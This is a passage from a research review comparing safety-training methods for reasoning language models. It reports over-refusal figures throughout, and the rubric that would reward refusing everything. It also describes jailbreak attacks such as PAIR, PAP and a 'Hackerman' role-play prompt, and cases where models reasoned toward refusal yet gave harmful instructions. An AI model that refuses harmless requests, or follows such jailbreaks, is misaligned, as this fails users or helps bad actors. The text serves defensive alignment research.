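| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 91.7 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 64.9 |

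SafeChain improved WildJailbreak scores in all four studies. WildJailbreak is the test closest to SafeChain's training prompts, about half of which are written as jailbreaks. The studies disagree about StrongREJECT, where requests are direct. Lee and colleagues also found that SafeChain made two smaller Qwen3 models safer on WildJailbreak but less safe on StrongREJECT. A little evidence suggests that SafeChain also helps against attacks spread over several messages. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested ten such attacks on each of three DeepSeek students, and 15 of the 30 succeeded before training on SafeChain and 8 after. On the 7-billion-parameter model, four attacks succeeded before training, two after SafeChain and none after STAR-1.

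The harm to Qwen3 may come from SafeChain's teacher, the 70-billion-parameter model that generated the examples. The untrained 7-billion-parameter student is less safe than this teacher, so it can become safer by imitating it. Qwen3-4B starts out much safer than the teacher, and after training on SafeChain its StrongREJECT score fell to 58.8%, close to the teacher's 55.3%. The filter had removed the teacher's unsafe responses, but the student could still have picked up its general readiness to engage with requests. None of these teams tested this explanation, and it does not account for the loss that Shen and colleagues also found on the 7-billion-parameter model.

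Shen and colleagues' result for STAR-1 is just as puzzling. They started from almost the same StrongREJECT score as Wang and colleagues and used the same dataset and the same kind of judge, but they reached 52.4% instead of 99.0%. The difference probably comes from the training settings or from how the models generated their answers. Each retest was also done by a team with its own method to promote, so the team had little reason to look for the best settings for older datasets.

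STAR-1 beat SafeChain on safety in all of these comparisons, so its advantage is well supported, but the size of that advantage is much less certain. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 added only 0.05 to the AttaQ score, and Jia and colleagues found an even smaller gain on IBM's Granite model.

### ReSA: 500 random examples

STAR-1 succeeded with 1,000 carefully selected examples. ByteDance's ReSA dataset provides a test of whether a small dataset needs such careful selection to work. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 80,426 examples in a fixed format. The trace first summarises the answer the user wants, even if that answer is harmful, then checks the summary against safety policies before the model answers or refuses. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise a request, but the danger becomes obvious once the model begins to plan an answer.

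To get harmful summaries, Cao and colleagues used Dolphin, a model trained without safety data, because it would not refuse. They kept only the answers to harmful prompts that Llama Guard marked as unsafe, the reverse of SafeChain's check. Another model condensed these answers into short summaries, and a third, given the relevant policy, wrote the safety analysis. About 56% of the prompts are harmless, almost the same share as in SafeChain. The traces can contain dangerous material, so a company using the method would have to hide them from users, although Cao and colleagues report that a later RL stage made the summaries safe too.

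They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on random samples of different sizes. They measured safety as the average share of safe responses to StrongREJECT requests, either in their original form or with one of three kinds of jailbreak.

| Examples | Safety | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
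| 500 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 80,426 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The model trained on 500 examples scored within five points of the one trained on the full dataset on safety. It also scored well above the 0.74 of the same model trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without this kind of reasoning. Cao and colleagues had filtered the full dataset for contradictions between the analysis and its conclusion, but they drew the 500 examples from it at random. A small set can therefore work without strict selection, at least when every trace follows the same template and the model mainly has to learn the procedure.

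The setup favoured the small sets. The model went through them 15 times, but through the full dataset only twice, and the test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Against one such attack, PAIR, even the model trained on the full dataset scored only 0.72. The starting model was also easier to improve than a reasoning model with no safety training. It already responded safely to 97% of the undisguised requests, so it mostly had to learn to recognise the same requests in disguise. The extra examples helped more with harmless prompts. With 100 examples, the model answered fewer of these than before training, and it needed 5,000 to answer more than before.

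## The Tsinghua study: the wording of the distillation prompt and the length of the reasoning

SafeChain and STAR-1 differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which choice matters most. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Huawei, ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the pool of harmful prompts and the number of examples the same, and changed how the teacher model wrote its responses. Training a small model on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 barely protected it against a strong jailbreak. When the researchers reworded the distillation prompt, training on the same teacher's new responses protected it well.

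### How the experiments worked

Zhang and colleagues put each of 200 harmful HarmBench questions into 20 hand-written jailbreak templates, making 4,000 prompts. A teacher model answered them, and ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks reasoning traces as well as answers, picked out the safe responses. The researchers randomly drew 1,000 of these for each dataset. They also added 100 harmless XSTest prompts with R1's responses, because models trained without them refused far more harmless requests.

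The researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, along with Qwen3-14B. They then asked each model 50 harmful questions from another collection, AdvBench, in three ways. The plain condition kept the original wording. PAP, an automated attack, rewrote each question as a persuasive appeal. PAIR, the strongest attack, used a second language model to read the target's reply, revise the prompt and try again, up to three times. The researchers used Llama Guard to judge the responses and measured over-refusal with the other 150 harmless prompts in XSTest.

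For the first dataset, called default, R1 received only the user's prompt, with no safety instruction. Training on this data cut the 7-billion-parameter student's attack success rate from 60% to 20% on plain questions, from 64% to 40% under PAP, and only from 66% to 54% under PAIR. Qwen3-14B already refused nearly all the plain questions, and training hardly helped it with the disguised ones. PAIR's success rate fell only from 92% to 90%.

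### Five faults in the traces

To find out why, the researchers studied R1's traces and identified five risky patterns. They then had OpenAI's o3 label the responses that contained them.

- **Lack of safety awareness.** The trace never recognises that the request is harmful. In one example, the user wants a film scene in which a policeman explains how to steal goods, and the model thinks only about suspense.
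- **Strong vacillation.** The trace recognises the harm but weighs up whether to provide the harmful content anyway, perhaps because the user might be writing a story.
- **Weak vacillation.** The trace rejects the harmful content but considers going along with the rest of the request, such as a character the user wants the model to play.
- **Harmful additions.** The trace gives away useful details while discussing the danger, for instance by naming ways to hide malicious code from antivirus software.
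- **Reasoning–answer inconsistency.** The trace and the answer disagree, typically because the model decides to refuse and then complies.

Weak vacillation is the least obvious of these faults. In one jailbreak, the user asks how to hire a hitman and demands two replies, one from "GPT" and one from "Hackerman", an unhinged character who doesn't care about consequences. The model decides not to give real instructions, then works out how to keep Hackerman in character without them. The trace contains nothing that would help anyone hire a killer, so it can easily pass a safety filter.

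The ReasoningShield filter removed many responses with the other faults, but the share with weak vacillation doubled from 0.33 to 0.66. The share rose because the filter discarded so many responses without that fault. For it to double, the filter must have discarded at least half of the original responses.

The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter student on three sets of 250 examples. One contained ordinary filtered responses, another had no faults except weak vacillation, and the last had no faults at all. Removing the other four faults did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

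This is probably because the student learns from R1 to play along as well as to refuse. R1 may be able to play Hackerman and still leave out the dangerous content, but a much smaller model may not. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because removing examples also changes the mix of prompts. Jailbreaks that require the model to play a character probably produce most of the weak vacillation, so the faultless set may contain fewer of them and more requests that are easy to refuse.

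Filtering out every faulty response would also leave only 6.6% of the data, or about 264 of the 4,000 responses. At that rate, a developer would need about 15,000 prompts to get 1,000 faultless examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to stop R1 from producing the faults.

### Three instructions for the same teacher

The Tsinghua researchers took one distillation prompt from *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which found that R1 often identified a risk but complied anyway. When asked how to organise a large event without alerting the police, for example, it raised ethical concerns and then recommended encrypted messaging and private invitations. Written policies in the style of deliberative alignment did not reliably solve the problem, because R1 sometimes reasoned that a request belonged in a less restrictive category. Zhang and Zeng's team therefore chose prompts that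 clearly deserved refusal and gave R1 a short instruction to refuse when it found an obvious risk.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a stricter instruction to address the remaining faults. The table paraphrases the clauses of both instructions and compares them with the default.

| Matter | Default | RealSafe | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | No instruction | Try to answer as well as possible | Assess the risks |
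| When to look for risks | No instruction | While thinking about the question | Before doing anything else |
| When to refuse | No instruction | When the risks are very apparent and clearly break rules or laws | When the request breaks rules or policies |
| Fictional or hypothetical requests | No instruction | No specific instruction | Refuse at once, look for no other way to fulfil the request, and ignore attempts to reframe it |
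| Harmful details | No instruction | No specific instruction | Give none in the trace or the answer |
| Link between trace and answer | No instruction | Decide to refuse in the trace, then refuse clearly with words such as "sorry" | Refuse in both, and begin the answer with "Sorry" |
| Requests without a clear risk | No instruction | Follow the user's request strictly | Fulfil the request |

The RealSafe prompt targets lack of safety awareness, and the extra clauses in the improved prompt target vacillation, harmful additions and inconsistency. Averaged over the four models, PAIR attacks succeeded 63% of the time after training on default data, 26% after training on data distilled with the RealSafe prompt, and 13% with the improved prompt.

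The improved prompt did not remove every fault. In one published training example, the user asks for a poison recipe in a reply that starts with a villain's laugh. R1 refuses to give the recipe but plans to start with the laugh, which counts as weak vacillation under the researchers' definition. One of the trained models wrote in its trace that it would refuse a request about a robbery and start with "Sorry". Its answer did start that way but then offered a step-by-step guide to fraud and theft.

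Models trained with the improved prompt also refused more harmless requests. Across the four models, refusals rose from 11 out of 600 with default data to 33 with the RealSafe prompt and 45 with the improved one. The researchers considered the increase acceptable.

XSTest may not detect another drawback of the improved prompt. The prompt tells R1 not to look for other ways to fulfil a harmful request, so a student could learn to refuse a whole story when it only needed to leave out one dangerous detail. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded safe partial help. A test of harmless prompts can't measure this difference because the prompts contain nothing the model needs to leave out.

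### The same prompt in RealSafe-R1

The wording of the prompt is only part of the training recipe. For the original RealSafe-R1 models, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used R1 as the teacher to build 15,000 examples from 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. They kept only explicit refusals and included no harmless prompts. They trained DeepSeek's student models on these examples for one pass, about 117 updates.

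They measured safety with the StrongREJECT evaluator, which scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.00 on plain requests and from 0.61 to 0.11 under PAIR. Average general ability barely changed, at 55.7% before training and 56.0% after.

However, the model fully refused 88.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 8.4%. *RealSafe-R1* calls the increase in such refusals slight, which understates it for this model. The problem was smaller in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%.

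Zhang and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model and found an over-refusal rate of 36.0%, less than half the original figure. They used 150 of the 250 harmless prompts and always picked the model's most probable next token, while the original team sampled responses with some randomness. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

The retest lets us compare two models with the same starting point, teacher and distillation prompt. The figures are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter student, all from Zhang and colleagues' tests.

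| Prompt and data | Attack success under PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe prompt, 1,000 harmful and 100 harmless examples | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| RealSafe prompt, 15,000 harmful examples | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| Improved prompt, 1,000 harmful and 100 harmless examples | 12.0 | 6.7 |

The improved prompt lowered PAIR's success rate by 20 points compared with the RealSafe prompt on the same amount of data. Keeping the RealSafe prompt but using the larger, harmful-only dataset lowered it by 24 points. So the wording matters, but the amount and mix of data can matter just as much.

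The improved prompt gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal than RealSafe-R1, but it had an advantage on the over-refusal test. Its training data included 100 prompts from XSTest, which also supplied the test prompts, while RealSafe-R1's data had no harmless prompts. The same advantage applies to the study's comparison with STAR-1, whose 7-billion-parameter model refused 34.0% of the test prompts.

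### How much 50 questions can show

Under PAIR, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the improved prompt gave 6 unsafe responses to 50 questions, or 12%. With so few questions, the underlying rate could be quite different. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of questions and $z=1.96$, the range is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

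For 6 out of 50, this interval runs from about 6% to 24%. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of interval in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* for unsafe rates on larger sets of 440 and 1,200 prompts.

The model trained on the default data gave 27 unsafe responses out of 50, for a range of 40% to 67%, so the improved prompt clearly did better. But that range overlaps with the untrained model's, which is 52% to 78%. The fall from 66% to 54% could therefore be chance, or the true benefit could be larger than 12 points.

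Pooling the four models gives 200 responses per dataset. The range is then 9% to 18% for the improved prompt and 20% to 32% for the RealSafe prompt, which suggests a real difference. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because all four models were tested on the same 50 questions.

### Changing the teacher and the number of examples

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter student with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher instead of R1. The improved prompt still beat the default, but by a smaller margin. PAIR's success rate fell from 48% to 30%, compared with 54% to 12% with R1. Over-refusal reached 13.3%, twice the rate with R1.

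The effect has the same direction across teachers, but its size depends heavily on the teacher, which qualifies Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their findings hold across teachers. Under PAIR, the improved prompt with Gemini did about as well as the RealSafe prompt with R1. The researchers wrote the improved prompt after studying R1's mistakes, so it may suit R1 better than other teachers.

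The Tsinghua researchers also trained the student on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Attack success was much lower with 1,000 examples than with 100, over-refusal was slightly higher, and general ability stayed about the same. This fits the ReSA result, where a few hundred examples gave most of the benefit.

Neither experiment shows precisely how many different examples a model needs. Training on a larger dataset also takes more updates unless researchers adjust the number of passes. In the Tsinghua study, one pass through 100 safety examples and 100 harmless ones takes about four updates, compared with about 23 for the standard dataset. Repeating the small dataset more often might make up some of the difference.

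### Short traces and checklists

Vacillation led the researchers to suspect that long reasoning could be harmful. For their "short" dataset, they asked GPT-4o to consider the safety of each request in a brief trace. For the "template" dataset, GPT-4o went through eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and marked whether each applied. In a "no reasoning" dataset, every harmful prompt had an empty trace followed by the same one-sentence refusal. The harmless examples kept their full traces.

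The table gives averages across the four models. Length is the average number of tokens in a response to a harmful prompt, and the other figures are percentages.

| Training data | Length | Attack success under PAIR | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| Default | 566 | 63.0 | 1.8 | 64.0 |
| RealSafe prompt | 435 | 26.0 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| Improved prompt | 397 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
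| Short | 155 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 63.7 |
| Template | 176 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 64.1 |
| No reasoning | 17 | 38.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

Short traces performed as well as those from the improved prompt at less than half the length. The template data gave the best protection against PAIR but also the most over-refusal. According to Zhang and colleagues, longer traces mostly add other interpretations of the request, such as that the user is only curious, and these rarely change the decision.

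R1 wrote the long traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones, so the comparison changes the teacher as well as the length. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces instead, the average attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter student was 14.7%, about twice the 7.3% with GPT-4o. The results show that short traces can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of length.

Other experiments suggest that longer reasoning doesn't make models safer by itself. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests three DeepSeek models with limits on the length of their reasoning. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to a handful, and was lowest with reasoning turned off. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high until the limit went below about 32 tokens. Latif and colleagues found that four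 Qwen3 models all gave unsafe answers more often with thinking mode on than off, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

Training on long reasoning traces can weaken a model's refusals even when the traces have nothing to do with safety. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared three base models trained on mathematics problems with long traces and on the same problems and solutions without them. Attack success rose substantially with the traces and much less without them. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to work around obstacles in mathematics and then treats its own refusal as another obstacle. Their case study includes models persuading themselves to give harmful answers, but a few examples can't establish the cause.

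In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether models use their reasoning traces at all when deciding whether to refuse. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activity at the first token of its trace. In four open models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the first fifth of the trace, different continuations usually led to the same decision. Between 71% and 92% of the trace's switches between refusing and complying had no significant effect on the outcome.

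This need not conflict with the finding that weak vacillation is harmful. Ri and colleagues studied how a sentence affects the rest of the same response, while Zhang and colleagues studied what a model learns from many such sentences. A hesitation that has no effect on the rest of R1's response could still teach a student model to go along with harmful requests from the start.

Ri and colleagues also trained models on existing safety datasets and found that this mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on a difficult set of prompts from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. If the models had learned from the traces to judge requests better, both error rates should have fallen.

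### Training without any reasoning

Short reasoning may be enough, but removing it completely had inconsistent effects in the Tsinghua study. The table compares each model before and after training on fixed refusals with empty reasoning traces. Attack success is the average over the three conditions, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
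| DeepSeek student, 7B | 63.3 → 63.3 | 93.0 → 90.8 | 33.1 → 31.9 |
| DeepSeek student, 8B | 60.0 → 34.7 | 63.8 → 59.2 | 38.6 → 31.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 → 1.3 | 95.4 → 93.6 | 63.9 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek student, 32B | 52.0 → 26.7 | 92.2 → 52.2 | 56.6 → 58.4 |

Qwen3-14B became very safe but lost more than half its programming score. The 32-billion-parameter student kept its programming score but lost 40 points in mathematics. These models may have started skipping their reasoning on some ordinary problems, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

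The researchers noticed that when a model recognised a harmful request immediately, it left its reasoning trace empty and refused. When it didn't, it reasoned as before and could still comply. The 7-billion-parameter student model still answered 62% of harmful questions asked without a jailbreak template. It may have learned to refuse the jailbreak templates in its training data but not the harmful questions inside them.

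Wang and colleagues had better results when they removed the traces from STAR-1, whose answers are more varied than a single fixed refusal. Training without traces raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average safety rate from 45.4% to 79.2%, while training with them raised it to 93.3%. Traces helped the 1.5-billion-parameter student most, adding 36 points, and the 8-billion-parameter student least, adding 5.

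In ordinary chat models, the result was reversed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a safety rate of 97.5% without traces and 93.8% with them, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 97.7% and 91.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar reasoning disrupts the safety training these models already have. In reasoning models, answers without traces cause the problem, because they don't match the way these models normally respond.

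This doesn't apply to every ordinary model. Hu and colleagues had found that traces made Llama-2-7B much more resistant to attack. They used different data and tests, so the value of traces may depend on the examples and attacks as well as on the type of model.

The damage to general ability also depends on how the training changes the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students on harmful requests paired with refusals. Updating all the parameters reduced accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. They then used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small correction:

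$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, $B$ is a matrix with $r$ columns, and $A$ is a matrix with $r$ rows. When $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, full training can change all $dk$ numbers independently. LoRA with $r=1$ trains only $d+k$ numbers, which limits how much training on refusals can disturb the model's other abilities.

The best LoRA-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter student beat the untrained model on every test of general ability, but their safety scores were about three points below those from full training. The 14-billion-parameter student lost a little accuracy. Refusal data therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's reasoning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety only on plain StrongREJECT requests, so it is unclear whether these models could resist the disguised requests that PAIR produces.

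### EASE: reasoning only about suspicious prompts

Ordinary chat models may need reasoning only for jailbreaks if they can refuse plain harmful requests without it. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues trained three such models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, to reason about jailbreaks and refuse plain harmful requests directly. They wanted the models to run quickly on phones and other small devices, where a long trace for every question would slow them down.

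In the first phase, a model learned to reason about safety by training on responses that DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model had written to 10,000 harmful prompts from STAR-1's larger pool. Afterwards, it reasoned about almost every prompt. Shi and colleagues then ran the original chat model on 10,000 jailbreaks and collected prompts that it failed to refuse. The second phase used 1,500 of these with reasoning traces, along with direct refusals of 1,000 plain harmful requests and direct answers to 1,750 ordinary prompts.

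The finished models used reasoning on 78% to 81% of WildJailbreak prompts, at most 4.5% of StrongREJECT requests and none of the general knowledge and mathematics questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The version of deliberative alignment in this comparison uses reasoning on every prompt. Response length is the average number of tokens per response on HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

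| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | HellaSwag response length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 29 |
| Direct refusals | 23.3 | 30 |
| Deliberative alignment | 11.7 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 31 |

Selective reasoning saved time but did not make the model safer. Without the second phase, attack success was slightly lower, at 6.5%, but HellaSwag responses averaged 272 tokens. The choice of jailbreaks for the second phase did affect safety. Attack success was 10.2% when Shi and colleagues picked them at random instead of using ones that had fooled the original model.

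The WildJailbreak result may overstate how well the model recognises danger, because the second phase used jailbreaks from the same collection. Shi and colleagues also did not test harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model could be reacting to the style. All three chat models already refused at least 95% of plain StrongREJECT requests before training, whereas DeepSeek's students comply with many of them, so the students might not be safe if they skipped the reasoning.

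## Whether the reasoning should quote rules, cite cases or do neither

The reasoning traces in deliberative alignment and STAR-1 refer to the relevant rules in written policies. Two studies from early 2026 found that long lists of rules can make small models easier to attack or more likely to refuse harmless requests. One proposes replacing most of the rules with example cases, and the other keeps the rules in a separate document that the model can search.

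In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of model behaviour around five values so that models can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The company is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

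### Statutes and precedents

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules to statutes and cases to legal precedents. In its example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, while one that had learned from cases might take into account that the target is a controlled teaching environment.

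The researchers wrote two prompts to test this idea. The full-rules prompt covers twelve categories of harm and has four levels: objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines. The model must cite the relevant passages before it decides whether to comply. The case prompt has a few short rules, some cases and an instruction to consider social norms and the law. Under both prompts, the model must write an analysis before its final response.

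The prompts differ in content as well as length. Under the full rules, the model should assume that users mean well, and it may discuss hazardous activities for educational purposes as long as it gives no instructions. In one published example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received these rules and a question about the techniques of professional hitmen. It classified the question as breaking no rule and gave an "informative and educational" answer. Violent crime was on the list of rules, so this answer isn't explained by Jin and colleagues' suggestion that long lists make models neglect hazards that aren't on them. The exception for educational discussion may have led the model to answer.

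With the case prompt, the same model refused right after concluding in its trace that it should provide an informative response, so the refusal didn't follow from the reasoning. The published excerpt of this prompt also contains no case. The study didn't test the short rules without cases, so its results can't show how much the cases contribute.

### What prompting did, and what training did

Jin and colleagues first gave the prompts to models without training them. They then trained models on traces written with each prompt and tested those models without the prompt. The table shows percentage attack success rates on StrongREJECT under PAIR and PAP. Deepthought-8B is a small open reasoning model.

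| Treatment | Llama-3-8B: PAIR | Llama-3-8B: PAP | Deepthought-8B: PAIR | Deepthought-8B: PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Prompt with full rules | 78.3 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Prompt with short rules and cases | 72.2 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| SFT on plain refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| SFT on traces from full rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| SFT on traces from cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
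| RL with cases (CADA) | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Both prompts protected Deepthought-8B but made Llama-3-8B much easier to attack. The case prompt did better than the full rules on both models, but on Llama-3-8B under PAIR the difference was only 6 points, while adding either prompt raised attack success by at least 28 points. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern. Its attack success rate under PAIR was 33.6% without a prompt, 58.5% with the full rules and 55.2% with cases. Most of the harm to the Llama models must therefore come from something the prompts share. The most likely cause is the instruction to write an analysis, which these ordinary chat models don't normally do before refusing.

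The full rules also made all three models less helpful on the harmless XSTest prompts. Jin and colleagues think the rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs.

For SFT, each model wrote its own traces, as in deliberative alignment, using only the rules for the request's category. GPT-4o then filtered them, and only 603 of Llama-3-8B's 5,509 responses passed, compared with 1,489 of Deepthought-8B's 3,509. The researchers took up to 50 examples from each category and repeated some to make a training set of 500. Llama-3-8B's set therefore had at most 257 different examples, only one of them about weapons of mass destruction. For the case version, the models answered the same requests again with the case prompt.

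Training on traces from full rules reduced attack success in all four columns of the table, and training on traces from cases reduced it further. The models trained on cases were also more helpful on harmless prompts than those trained on rules. However, training on cases still slightly lowered the share of these prompts that the models answered, from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought-8B.

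Some of the advantage of cases over rules may come from plain refusals in the case data. In one training example, about hiding a camera to spy on a roommate, the analysis is just a stock refusal. In three of the four columns, training only on plain refusals protected better than training on cases. It also made the models much less helpful, so plain refusals can't explain why the case data did better on harmless prompts.

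### RL in CADA

Case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), the method that Jin and colleagues recommend, replaces SFT with RL. The training set has 500 harmful requests and no harmless ones. The model writes several responses to each request, guided by the short rules and cases, and each response earns the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the model complies}\\ 0 & \text{if it refuses without reasoning}\\ 1 & \text{if it refuses after reasoning}\end{cases}$$

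Training subtracts a running average of recent rewards from each reward, so the model learns to favour responses that score better than its recent ones. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the trained model close to the original.

This reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning or on whether the model still answers harmless requests. A model could get the full reward by writing one sentence of analysis and refusing everything. Jin and colleagues considered a stricter judge unnecessary because the reasoning was usually sound when the model refused.

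CADA did not increase over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama-3-8B (about three more prompts out of 250) and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought-8B (about six more). Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, changed by at most 0.2 points.

The low reward for plain refusals may explain this better than the cases do. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They paired each case-based response with a plain refusal marked as worse. These models also answered slightly more harmless prompts than before training, but they resisted attacks less well than those trained with CADA.

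CADA clearly improved on SFT with cases, but Jin and colleagues didn't run the same RL with full rules, so their results don't show that cases are better than rules once RL is involved. CADA also protected Deepthought-8B much less than plain refusals did. PAIR attacks succeeded 76.2% of the time with CADA, compared with 51.4% with plain refusals.

### Letting the model look up the rules

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, from February 2026, proposes a different solution, adaptive safe context learning (ASCL). The researchers put 107 rules in 21 categories into a searchable document. The model starts reasoning without seeing the rules. If its reasoning identifies a possible problem, the model writes a query, and a search tool returns the closest rules (three by default). The model then reasons again and answers.

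In one example, a user asks for a fictional plan for getting the floor plan of a secure building without permission. The model searches for "unauthorized access to secure facilities" and retrieves rules about bypassing safety mechanisms, exploiting security weaknesses and leaking secrets. It then reasons that it can write the story if it leaves out usable techniques.

The researchers argue that memorising detailed rules is useless because a prompt can provide much of the same protection. A one-sentence reminder not to break laws or safety policies raised Qwen3-8B's average safety rate from 68.9% to 84.2%. When a longer prompt listed all 21 categories, or software added three rules to every prompt, the models often matched harmless requests to rules that didn't apply.

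They saw the same mistake in a model trained on STAR-1 with extra harmless examples. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", the model connected the question to its policy on harassment and refused. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* also attributes a STAR-1 model's refusal to policy-based reasoning, in response to a harmless request containing the word "weed". These examples don't show how often rules cause such mistakes.

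The ASCL paper tests the idea more directly by rewriting its training examples without the searches. Phrases such as "I should retrieve the relevant safety policies" became "According to my safety guidelines". After SFT and RL, the models trained on this version had the lowest general ability of the four versions compared. This is better evidence against putting rules in the traces, but the main results conflict with it. STAR-1 models, whose training traces cite rules, scored slightly higher on general ability than the final ASCL models at all three sizes tested.

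The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent. The over-refusal column is the average over five tests, and the next column leaves out OR-Bench-Hard because ASCL's harmless training prompts came from the same OR-Bench collection.

| Version | Safety rate | Over-refusal | Without OR-Bench-Hard | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 | – |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2 | 12.7 | 5.7 | – |
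| ASCL by prompting alone | 96.6 | 22.7 | 10.5 | 83.2 |
| STAR-1 | 91.2 | 18.9 | 10.0 | 81.1 |
| ASCL after SFT | 97.2 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 81.3 |
| ASCL after SFT and RL | 99.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 80.8 |

Letting the model choose when to read the rules did not prevent over-refusal, which was higher with the ASCL prompt than with STAR-1. RL made the biggest difference. About 73% of the RL prompts were harmless, and the model received 1.5 points for answering one safely but 0.5 for refusing it. The same classifier, Qwen3Guard, provided these rewards and judged the final tests, so the final scores may partly reflect that classifier's biases.

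### How IFPO counters the habit of searching

During RL, the model began to search for rules too often. It was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Response $i$, with reward $R_i$, has advantage $(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When most responses include a search, most of the successful ones do too, so training can reinforce searching even if the searches didn't help.

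Inverse frequency policy optimisation (IFPO) gives more weight to whichever choice is rarer in the group. Let $n$ be the number of responses and $N_i$ the number that made the same choice as response $i$ about whether to search. IFPO multiplies the advantage of response $i$ by

$$w_i=\frac{(n/N_i)^\tau}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(n/N_j)^\tau}$$

The researchers set $\tau=0.5$, generated eight responses per prompt, and limited the weights to a fixed range, which the following example ignores.

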